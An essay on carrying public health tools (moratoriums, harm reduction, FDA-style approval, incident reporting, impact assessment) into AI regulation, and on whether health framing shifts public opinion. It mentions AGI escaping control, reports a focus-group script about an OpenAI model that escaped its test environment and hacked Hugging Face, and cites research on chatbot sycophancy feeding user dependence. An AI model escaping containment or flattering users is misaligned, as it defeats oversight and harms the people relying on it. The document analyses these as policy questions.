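Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Jecker and colleagues think the subject "sells" too well. They say it makes invented facts, lost creative work and breaches of privacy look trivial, and draws donors' money to philosophers who study future machines. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. It suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation.

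Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that governments need to regulate both. Decisions they make about today's AI may limit what they can do about later systems. He objects that *Nature*'s editors had no expertise strong enough to rule out a catastrophe that leading AI scientists consider possible. Because wrongly ignoring such a danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

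This answers the claim that nobody should discuss extinction, but the critics also have a point about resources. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both risks. Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about the other is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments. Whether a company profits from a warning also has little bearing on whether the warning is true, because a product might be dangerous even if the company exaggerates its power.

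The harm-spectrum approach includes both kinds of harm, but writers who use it must still choose which to emphasize. Faerron Guzmán gives much more space to inequality than to misaligned machines, and Armitage does the reverse.

### One range, several causes

A wrong diagnosis doesn't grow into an AGI that resists shutdown, though ranking harms by severity can make them look like stages of a single problem. The two harms need different kinds of prevention, just as a health department may count burns and drownings together as injuries but use safer stoves to prevent burns and lifeguards to prevent drownings.

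Erren and colleagues, writing about medical advice from chatbots, move very quickly from one end of the range of harms to the other. They quote the extinction statement as a "powerful call for ethical discourse" and conclude that "given the stakes" people should at first err on the side of caution. The stakes in the statement are human extinction, but their own proposals concern encryption, conflicts of interest and a code of conduct for AI in health care. These are sensible ways to protect patients whether or not AI threatens extinction, but they would do almost nothing to stop an AGI from escaping human control.

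Defenders of the harm-spectrum approach can reply that different harms sometimes share a cause. Secretive companies, weak regulators and competition between countries could make both biased software and uncontrolled AGI more likely. Faerron Guzmán also allows for different remedies within one treaty: it would ban autonomous weapons but regulate mass surveillance. The approach works best when writers say which cause each measure addresses.

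## What health researchers proposed, and which proposals were new

People have tried to apply at least five measures from medicine to AI: a ban or moratorium, harm reduction, approval before sale, monitoring after sale, and health impact assessment. Health researchers have argued for several of these, but lawyers and AI policy groups often proposed them first, using medicine as their model. Publication dates show who proposed a measure first, but tracing who copied whom also requires citations.

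### Bans and moratoriums

Biologists have halted their own work before. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. The next year researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. This was easier because few laboratories could do the work and the scientists could specify exactly which experiments they meant.

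Nobody can yet define self-improving AGI so clearly, and it was the target of the doctors' moratorium call in 2023. A halt to development would also not affect existing models. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and altering the model, and no agency can recall the copies the way a manufacturer recalls a bad batch of pills.

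The doctors were echoing earlier calls for a moratorium. Stanford HAI's *Urgent Call for AI to “Do No Harm” in Biomedicine* (2023) describes a narrower proposal that Stanford researchers made that September. Carole Federico, Artem Trotsyuk and three Stanford professors started from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles that Trotsyuk said "has no teeth". They paired each main recommendation with a precedent. The government could set acceptable levels of risk for the biomedical AI research it funds, as the European Union does for AI products, and ban some kinds of research altogether. It could also give grant applications a special review like the one for embryonic stem cell research.

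These researchers presented borrowing from existing schemes as an advantage, because officials already knew how to run them. A funding ban is also easy to enforce, since the government can withhold the money. But a company that trains a general-purpose model with its investors' money doesn't need a federal grant.

### Harm reduction in the 2024 JMIR paper

Harm reduction means lowering the damage done by an activity that will continue, instead of banning it. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* traces the approach mainly to work with people who inject drugs. Health workers give them clean needles, which prevents HIV infections without requiring anyone to stop injecting.

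*AI Governance* (2024), an article in *JMIR Public Health and Surveillance*, applies this thinking to the choice between two kinds of rules for AI. Traditional laws carry penalties, but legislatures write them slowly, and to penalize anything they must clearly define what they forbid. A narrow definition of AI may not cover the next generation of systems, while a broad one leaves developers unsure what the law covers. "Soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary, can change much faster but is hard to enforce. Cason Schmit, a lawyer at a school of public health, and his co-authors conclude that governments should probably start with soft law, because a workable measure now may do more good than an ideal one that is never adopted.

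The researchers don't want to rely on goodwill alone, so they suggest that a regulator could treat companies more leniently if they followed an agreed standard, or exempt them from certain rules. Their example is the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals. Federal and state regulators use its standards in their own oversight. In an earlier article in *Science*, the researchers proposed writing ethical standards into the licences under which people use AI. A quasi-governmental regulator would pool the rights to enforce those licences.

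Hospital accreditation has force because the government backs it, so it is better evidence for combining voluntary and mandatory rules than for starting with voluntary ones. The licensing idea is more inventive. It would apply even to published model weights, since a licence can accompany every copy, but it would not stop someone willing to break the licence.

The paper's second proposal uses the social determinants of health to weigh benefits against harms. Software might help a hospital deploy its staff efficiently but treat racial groups differently. Efficiency and unfairness are hard to compare, but public health researchers have measured how discrimination affects people's health, so an official could compare the health effects of each. Schmit and his co-authors also describe a developer who must choose between two ways of correcting a biased model. The one that leaves slightly more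 bias overall could be the better choice if the remaining bias makes outcomes more equal.

Their third proposal is that AI policymakers use the ethics of public health, because American privacy rules still depend on notices and consent forms, which can't address what a model does to a whole population. Medical ethics developed around a doctor and a patient, or a researcher and a volunteer, and it relies heavily on individual consent. By 1991 an international council of medical science organisations had acknowledged that this was inadequate for studies of whole groups. The WHO's 2017 guidance on disease surveillance instead balances the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. But an ethics that gives weight to the common good can also justify using data from people who object, and the four principles don't determine when it should.

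Finally, the paper recommends One Health, an approach that treats the health of people, animals and the environment together. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics on farms as well as in hospitals, so anyone tracking resistance needs data from doctors, vets and farmers. If lawmakers wrote separate AI rules for each industry, they could accidentally prevent this work. The authors worry here about too much regulation, or the wrong kind, and elsewhere they ask for public health experts to help ensure rules don't prohibit useful tools.

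They write that they know of no earlier "deliberate application of a public health lens" in developing AI governance. This is plausible if they mean official frameworks, since they cite a review of 638 soft-law frameworks in which only 5 of 78 themes concerned health and none focused on public health. It would be wrong if they meant the literature, because the *Lancet* and *Financial Times* commission used such a lens in 2021, as did Federspiel and colleagues in 2023.

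The phrase "harm reduction" was not new either. In *A Harm-Reduction Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, Altman, Wood and Vayena (2018) proposed judging algorithms by their foreseeable effects on people's well-being. They considered a decision unfair if it predictably harms some people far out of proportion to the benefits for others, or if disadvantaged groups bear more of the harm that produces those benefits. They used harm reduction to define fairness, while the 2024 paper used it to choose between kinds of law, which seems to be an original use.

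### Harm reduction against the moratorium

Both the 2024 paper and the doctors' 2023 paper draw on the authority of public health, but they start from opposite assumptions. Harm reduction assumes that the activity will continue whatever the authorities do, while a moratorium assumes that governments can stop it. The first assumption is more realistic if hundreds of companies in many countries can build a system, though a halt is at least possible if only a few can.

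The two papers also address different harms. The 2024 paper mentions the "existential threat" in half a sentence, then turns to widening inequality, which governments can reduce gradually as they learn more. Federspiel and colleagues wanted a halt because a machine might escape control. Learning from mistakes is a poor plan when the first one could leave no chance to correct it, so needle exchanges are not a useful model for that case.

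Who bears the risk also differs. People who inject drugs bear much of the danger themselves, and they may avoid health services that threaten them with punishment. An AI developer is a business whose products can hurt other people, so leniency towards it needs a different defence. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* stays closer to harm reduction for drug use, because it addresses patients and clinicians who will consult chatbots anyway. It recommends education, clear guidelines and safety features instead of outright bans.

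A government could follow both papers by forbidding self-improving AGI and using flexible standards for hospital software. The papers conflict over the most capable general-purpose models. The doctors' moratorium would end once effective regulation was in place, but the 2024 paper argues that such regulation may be out of date soon after it passes. If that is right, the moratorium would either last a very long time or end with only a weak law in place.

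### Approval before sale

Under premarket approval, a company may sell a product only after a regulator accepts evidence of its safety and benefit. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. *Safe before sale* (2023), a paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI policy group, draws on interviews with 20 experts and describes this process for the riskiest devices. The company agrees on a test protocol with the FDA and must pass one "approval gate" before trying the device on people and another before selling it. The FDA can inspect the company's data at any time, and the company must report failures once the device is on sale.

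Regulators normally approve a drug at a stated dose for a stated condition, called its indication. Researchers test it by giving that dose to patients with that condition and comparing them with patients who did not get it. A general-purpose AI model has no stated dose or indication. One user may ask it about chest pain while another has it write computer code, and its developer can't list all the uses, let alone run a trial of each.

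Lawyers were the first to propose this system for AI. In March 2016, Andrew Tutt, who worked at the US Department of Justice, outlined it in a law blog post called *An FDA for Algorithms*. He suggested that an agency could keep complex algorithms for uses such as self-driving cars off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective (Tutt, 2016). In the full article, published a year later under the same title, Tutt (2017) argued that lawsuits and criminal law could not deal with machines whose failures even their makers can't explain. For example, when IBM's Watson computer answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, its programmers did not really know why.

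The agency Tutt proposed would approve a dangerous algorithm if its maker had taken steps against misuse and showed that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. In a footnote, he also quoted Yudkowsky on how different artificial minds could be from human ones. Tutt, a lawyer, had therefore combined drug regulation with writing on AI risk about six years before the doctors' paper.

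The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed one approval gate for the general-purpose model and another for high-risk products that other companies build on it. Developers would also have to notify the regulator of large training runs and pay fees to fund outside audits. The institute judged these models to be more novel than the FDA's riskiest class of devices and at least as complex. It conceded that the FDA mostly tests products in narrow settings, so the agency's methods could miss unexpected abilities or harms to society as a whole. It also warned that high compliance costs could favour large companies.

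The AI Now Institute (2024), an American policy group, preferred to require checks on the finished product rather than the underlying model, because a tester at least knows what the product is for. It thought that listing every possible harm of the model in advance might be impossible, and that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide. It still wanted developers to document their models.

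The AI Now Institute has the better argument about everyday errors, which depend heavily on how people use a model. But some dangers are much the same whatever product uses the model. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it makes sense to test for that once, before release, rather than separately in every product. A regulator could therefore check general-purpose models for a short list of severe dangers without certifying them as safe for everything. These checks would still come too late if a model caused a disaster during development, which is why notice of training runs matters.

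In 2024, researchers began to study approval rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a separate subject. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined them in *An FDA for AI?*. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites their paper and sets out an approval scheme, including some recommendations for governments to carry out before introducing approval.

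On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is not even draft guidance and consists largely of 26 questions. In it, the FDA describes a possible approach that draws on how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm the results in clinical use. Medical students are not examined on every illness, so a similar approach may suit a device with many uses better than a conventional trial does. The weakness is that passing a hard exam is less reliable evidence that a model can handle easier cases than it is for a person.

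Regulators would also rate a device both on how independently it acts and on how much damage a wrong answer could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that idea in principle but warns that a badly designed system could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA also asks about "master files" for general-purpose models. A supplier can already put confidential information in such a file, and the agency can consult it when another company applies to sell a product containing the supplier's part. A master file could give the regulator information about a model even if its developer won't share it with the company making the device.

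Doctors and hospitals have mostly argued about who should be held responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care groups lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. The American Medical Association asked for oversight in proportion to risk, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* announces a policy against licensing AI as a doctor. These positions are reasonable for people who will use the devices, but they don't address what a model does outside medicine.

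### Reports of harm after release

A trial can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people then take it, about 100 will be harmed. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm after a product is in use. This is called post-market surveillance, or pharmacovigilance when the product is a medicine.

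The problem is worse for AI. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million replies, testers who ask it 10,000 questions have about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a billion replies to the public would include about 1,000.

Peter Embí, a physician who studies medical data, made an early proposal. In Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, he recalled that someone at a research meeting had asked how people would deal with the unintended effects of machine learning. He answered that they would need something like pharmacovigilance, and called it "algorithmovigilance". He published the idea in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) shows that he was particularly concerned about biased algorithms. He presented the idea to a federal advisory committee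 on health information technology in April 2024 (Embí 2024). *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, from the French research centre CRESS, credits him with the term and adapts five principles of drug monitoring to medical AI.

Even this proposal resembled one a lawyer had already published. William Nicholson Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, wanted companies to disclose enough about medical algorithms for hospitals, insurers and other health care providers to keep evaluating them, supplementing the FDA's review.

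AI policy researchers later extended the idea beyond medicine. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew lessons from reporting systems in other sectors. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, credit public health with long experience of such systems. Their design, the most practical, would require companies to report only a narrow set of severe events and let anyone report lesser ones voluntarily. If the duty were too broad, companies might withhold information or send the regulator too many useless reports.

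Gailmard and colleagues also consider cost. A reporting system needs less money and expertise at the start than licensing or audits do. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while the AI company Anthropic had raised $4 billion from Amazon alone. A reporting system can also draw on fields other than medicine. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by computer scientists and policy experts that was inspired by "white-hat" hackers, who look for security holes so they can be fixed.

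Reporting works well for drugs partly because a doctor knows what the patient took, whereas someone turned down for a loan may never learn that an algorithm was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that general-purpose models can show new abilities after release and cause many different kinds of harm, which makes incidents hard to foresee and classify.

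A regulator must also be able to act on what it learns. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have it compel developers and websites that host models to withdraw dangerous ones. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. If the harm is extinction, a report of it would come too late, but reports of near misses, which both the institute and Gailmard and colleagues want to include, could still give some warning.

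### Health impact assessment

Of the five measures, health impact assessment is the most distinctive to public health. Before a government approves a project such as an airport or a housing scheme, assessors estimate how it would affect the health of different groups and suggest changes. An airport might bring jobs to one district and noise to another, so assessors look at who gains and who loses as well as the total effect.

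This kind of assessment would suit a plan to automate a welfare office or a large employer's work. Assessors could estimate how many people would lose income, draw on research on unemployment and illness, and recommend support before the damage occurred. Oddly, neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 paper included such an assessment among its demands, though both rely on the social determinants of health.

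The closest proposals are narrower. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* recommends an ethical impact assessment for AI in disease surveillance, which would require an agency to show why it needs the data and whether a less intrusive method would work. The Stanford group wanted researchers to consider a project's effects before their institution released the money. According to *AI Governance*, a United Nations advisory body also called for regular assessment of AI's effects on public health, though this is more a goal than a procedure.

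An assessor needs a specific project and population. A new general-purpose model has neither, because its uses are open-ended and its users may live anywhere. A government could assess its own plan to use the model, but not the model's effects worldwide.

### Who had the ideas first

| Instrument | Origin in science or health | Early proposal for AI | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Halt to gene-joining experiments, 1974 | Pause letter, March 2023 | No agreed line around what it covers |
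| Harm reduction | Clean needles for people who inject drugs | Altman and colleagues, 2018, on fairness | Unsuited to harm that nobody can undo |
| Premarket approval | Medicines and medical devices | Tutt, 2016 | No fixed indication or dose |
| Post-market surveillance | Pharmacovigilance | Price, 2017; Embí, 2021 | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Health impact assessment | Airports, roads and housing | Only partial versions | Needs a definite project and population |

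Policy writers borrowed the idea of regulatory approval, and much of incident reporting, from medical institutions, especially the FDA. They did not need doctors' warnings about AI to do so. Health bodies made similar proposals later. In January 2024, the WHO recommended regulatory approval of large models for health care, a month after the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for approval of general-purpose models in every field. *Beyond explainability* calls on public health agencies to regulate AI in their own field as they regulate vaccines and drugs.

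Some health researchers also borrowed ideas from AI safety organisations. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* (de Lima, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), written by health researchers from Brazil, took its four categories of catastrophic risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation. The paper called in general terms for regulation and international cooperation. Its most specific suggestion was software that traces an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Other researchers had already built a version that identified the correct laboratory more than 70% of the time.

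Health researchers' proposals are more original where they draw on knowledge that AI developers and lawyers lack. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports early evidence about general-purpose chatbots that people use for company and emotional support. Heavy use may be linked to loneliness and dependence, and flattering answers may make people less able to correct themselves. The paper proposes tests of psychological safety, independent studies that follow users over time, and public monitoring after release. Tests of single answers would miss dependence that develops over months, and mental health researchers already know how to follow people for that long. They would still have to work out whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

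## Whether a health frame changes public opinion

Doctors may win more support for a proposal, even one that someone else made first, if people take a danger more seriously when it is called a threat to health. No published experiment appears to have tested this for AI, either by comparing a public health warning with another kind or by using a doctor as the messenger. Researchers have tested other messages about AI, and many have tested health messages about climate change. The climate messages often raised support for policies, usually slightly, but rarely led people to take political action.

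### Messages and messengers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a health message about AI, and was written by people who want to build public pressure for regulation. It tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last, and mental health also did badly.

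One message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them "doubt what's even real anymore", accounted for much of the poor result for mental health. Without that message, people chose the theme as best and worst about equally often. The themes also overlap. In focus groups, people talking about children kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. A doctor would call those deaths a health problem, and could say the same about illness that follows losing a job. The test is useful for deciding which harms to talk about, but it can't show whether calling them health threats adds anything. People only ranked the messages, so a winning message may not have changed anyone's opinion.

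Experiments on messengers give little reason to expect that a doctor's title alone would change opinion much. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29 points. They raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points, from an average of about 42. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist affected only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

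The two messengers were quite similar, however, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. A doctor and a technology executive might differ more. The experiment also shows how much a belief can change without changing policy views.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified,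 and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that a real event can persuade people whom an expert's warning does not. Doctors can describe real events, such as suicides and wrong diagnoses, but these are not examples of a machine escaping control. In the first round, people also supported six specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners for those measures may not need to persuade people to worry about it.

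### Extinction headlines and present harms

The doctors' 2023 paper discussed both AGI and present harms, which would be a poor strategy if talk of extinction made readers care less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect with 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

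Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risk, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style would not differ between the groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

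The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31* |
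| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | -0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which was not quite statistically significant. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, although that experiment had no British participants. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

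This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also report no follow-up survey of the same people, so the effects may have faded within days.

### Health messages about climate change

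Climate campaigners have used health framing for much longer, partly because the link between climate change and health was new to many people. In 2014, 61% of Americans had given little or no thought to how global warming might affect health, according to *Communication research to improve engagement with climate change and human health*.

*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies with 183,486 participants. Most of the studies were American, and most concerned climate change or pollution. Nine compared how health and environmental messages affected policy support in separate groups of people. Of these, five found more support after the health message and four found no difference. Health messages led to more support than economic ones in all three comparisons of the two. The research isn't very strong. Only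 8 of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of five quality criteria, and the others often fell short because researchers had not reported how they assigned people to groups.

In the broadest experiment, run in October 2020, about 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States saw pairs of climate messages and chose the one that made them more likely to support climate policies. *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health* reports that health and environmental messages did better than those about the economy or migration. The health message had a clear effect in every country except Germany. It also appealed to people who were unconcerned about climate change, mainly in China and the United States. However, participants were judging how persuasive the messages were, which people may not do accurately, and they did so during a pandemic, when health was a widespread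 concern.

Health messages may also provoke less hostility. In an American experiment from December 2010, 1,127 people read an article about climate change as a danger to the environment, to health or to national security, and marked the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the national security article angered people who already doubted climate change. The difference in hope was only marginally significant, however, and Chan and colleagues count the experiment among those that found no effect on hope. *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* found that hopeful people were more likely to support climate policies, though this doesn't prove that hope caused the support.

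Health framing has usually had a small effect on policy support where researchers have measured it. *Factors and framing effects in support for net zero policies* tested health, economic and climate arguments for eight British policies. The health argument raised support for three: subsidies for electric vehicles, environmental pricing and sustainable pensions. Differences between the arguments accounted for 1.5%, 1.2% and 0.4% of the variation in people's answers. Pensions were the only policy for which the health argument raised support and the other two did not.

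Opponents can also counter a health frame. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues tested public health and three other positive frames on Americans, alongside a message denying climate change. The positive frames had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but the denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Companies that promise cures from AI would probably counter a health warning about it too.

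Health framing does worst at prompting political action. Chan and colleagues found four randomised trials that recorded whether readers took action, such as clicking a link to sign a petition. In two, the health message made no difference, and in the other two it made people less likely to act than an ordinary climate message did. An experiment with 335 members of the Canadian Parliament found no evidence that health arguments led to more posts in favour of climate action than environmental arguments did. Health messages were better at getting people to protect themselves, for example by checking air quality. A medical warning about AI might similarly lead someone to double-check a chatbot's advice without making them any more likely to write to a legislator.

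How long any of this lasts is mostly unknown. Chan and colleagues ask future researchers to study long-term, real-world outcomes.

### Whom people trust and what they fear

Doctors probably have an advantage over AI companies as messengers about AI's dangers, but no current survey seems to have compared the two. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025) reports two nationally representative American surveys in which most people were reluctant to let ChatGPT or similar tools diagnose them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. *The guarded engagement loop* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that confidence in AI companies to protect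 personal data fell from 50% in 2023 to 47% in 2024.

These surveys asked different questions, so subtracting one figure from another doesn't give the size of the doctors' advantage. A patient who trusts a doctor about chest pain may still doubt that the doctor knows whether a machine could develop its own goals.

Relying on trust in doctors may also have drawbacks. In some countries, including the United States, people's trust in health authorities came to depend more on their party after COVID-19. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, but that these views were less politicised. A warning from a health agency could therefore make opinion on AI more partisan. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that clinicians were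 still more credible than AI, but that people sceptical of medical authority may rate AI's advice more favourably. If so, some of the people who most need a warning about medical chatbots would be the hardest for doctors to persuade.

Which harms people fear most depends on how the question is asked. In the five-country survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In various polls, around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% feared it could stir up political chaos. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement in July 2023, and that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey.

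By these percentages, people worry about extinction roughly as much as they worry about jobs. But it is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, and when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages, existential risk lost. The public also ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem. This gives doctors an opening, because they can connect AI to unemployment and mental health, which people already care about. Even so, concern about jobs may not become political, since people in focus groups often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

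### From climate change to AI

The climate results are the best available guide, but they probably overstate how well health framing would work for the doctors' moratorium. Climate campaigners can point to heatwaves and polluted air, which have already made people ill. Participants in two of the studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed wanted credible statistics and real people's experiences. Doctors can supply both for chatbot errors, but not for AGI, and they cannot make up for this by making the danger sound worse. In one of the reviewed experiments, people who read a more catastrophic account of biodiversity loss felt less threatened than those who read the same facts in milder language.

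People also respond well to hearing what they would gain. Closing a coal plant cleans the air, so a doctor can promise healthier lungs as well as a safer climate. Halting AGI development offers no such immediate health benefit, while companies can promise longer lives if development continues. Participants in Engagious' focus groups did not believe many of those promises, so the companies' advantage is smaller than it looks.

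Conservatives may also respond differently to security arguments about AI than to those about climate change. The national security article angered Americans who doubted climate change, many of them conservative, but Trump voters were among those who responded best to messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction. A campaigner who relied on the climate research to choose health over security for AI could be giving up the argument that works best with those voters.

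## Which coalitions formed

Since May 2023, a few doctors, including some from the campaign against nuclear weapons, have warned publicly about AI in general and borrowed wording from AI safety organisations, while the large medical associations have concentrated on AI in patient care. Both groups want more evidence of safety, but there is little sign so far that they work together.

### The extinction statement

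In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. According to its introduction, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The organisers kept the statement short to make this easier, and they wanted experts to see how many others shared the concern.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the signers as a "historic coalition" of AI experts with philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate. Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, also signed, so the AI researchers had found allies in nuclear disarmament, the field in which International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) works. The press release doesn't mention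 physicians, though some may have signed.

People who signed the same sentence also did not necessarily work together. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, which shows that the signatures were genuine but not that the signers agreed on anything beyond the sentence. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, and their companies went on competing to build more capable models.

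### From "risk of extinction" to "severe harm"

In May 2025 Armitage complained that health professionals were ignoring AGI. Sixteen months later he launched Physicians for AI Safety with two other doctors: Esha Khurana, a psychiatrist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and Erik Jentzen, a German physician working in Basel. On 29 October 2026 the three introduced it to British general practitioners in an article, Armitage (2026), *Physicians for AI Safety*. They too ask people to sign a single sentence. They don't mention the 2023 statement in the article, but their sentence is so similar that they almost certainly adapted it from that statement.

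| Part of the sentence | Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Physicians for AI Safety, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Mitigating" | "Preventing" |
| Danger | "the risk of extinction from AI" | "severe harm from AI" |
| Demand | "should be a global priority" | The same |
| Comparison | "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" |

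The most important change from the 2023 sentence to the 2026 one is the danger they refer to. A doctor who thinks human extinction is science fiction could not honestly sign the first, but could sign the second out of concern about engineered germs, or about chatbots that encourage patients to harm themselves. Some critics of the extinction statement could also sign the 2026 sentence. In 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that these critics were worried about biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's effect on the climate.

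The smaller changes also make the sentence easier for a doctor to accept. "Preventing" is ordinary public health language, and it is more ambitious than "mitigating", since mitigating a risk can leave much of it in place. The founders dropped the word "risk", so a signer can think of harms that have already happened and doesn't need a view on how likely a future disaster is.

The signed statement did not define "severe". In *First, do NOHARM*, physicians used the word for harm to a single patient. Next to pandemics and nuclear war, it suggests harm on a far larger scale, but a signer may have meant either.

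Armitage and his co-founders say they kept the sentence short so that doctors could express concern without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. Its brevity probably attracts more signatures but makes them harder to interpret. The founders hope to show wide concern among doctors about advanced AI, which they call "an enormous threat to public health". However, the sentence does not contain the word "advanced". A doctor who objects only to an insurer's biased software could sign it, and the founders might count that doctor among those who fear advanced AI.

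In their article, the founders take firmer positions, which signers don't have to share. They oppose deploying advanced AI systems that lack "proven safeguards against harm", and so put the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread participants did. They support safety research, independent third-party evaluation, protection against misuse, openness about capabilities and accidents, and national and international rules.

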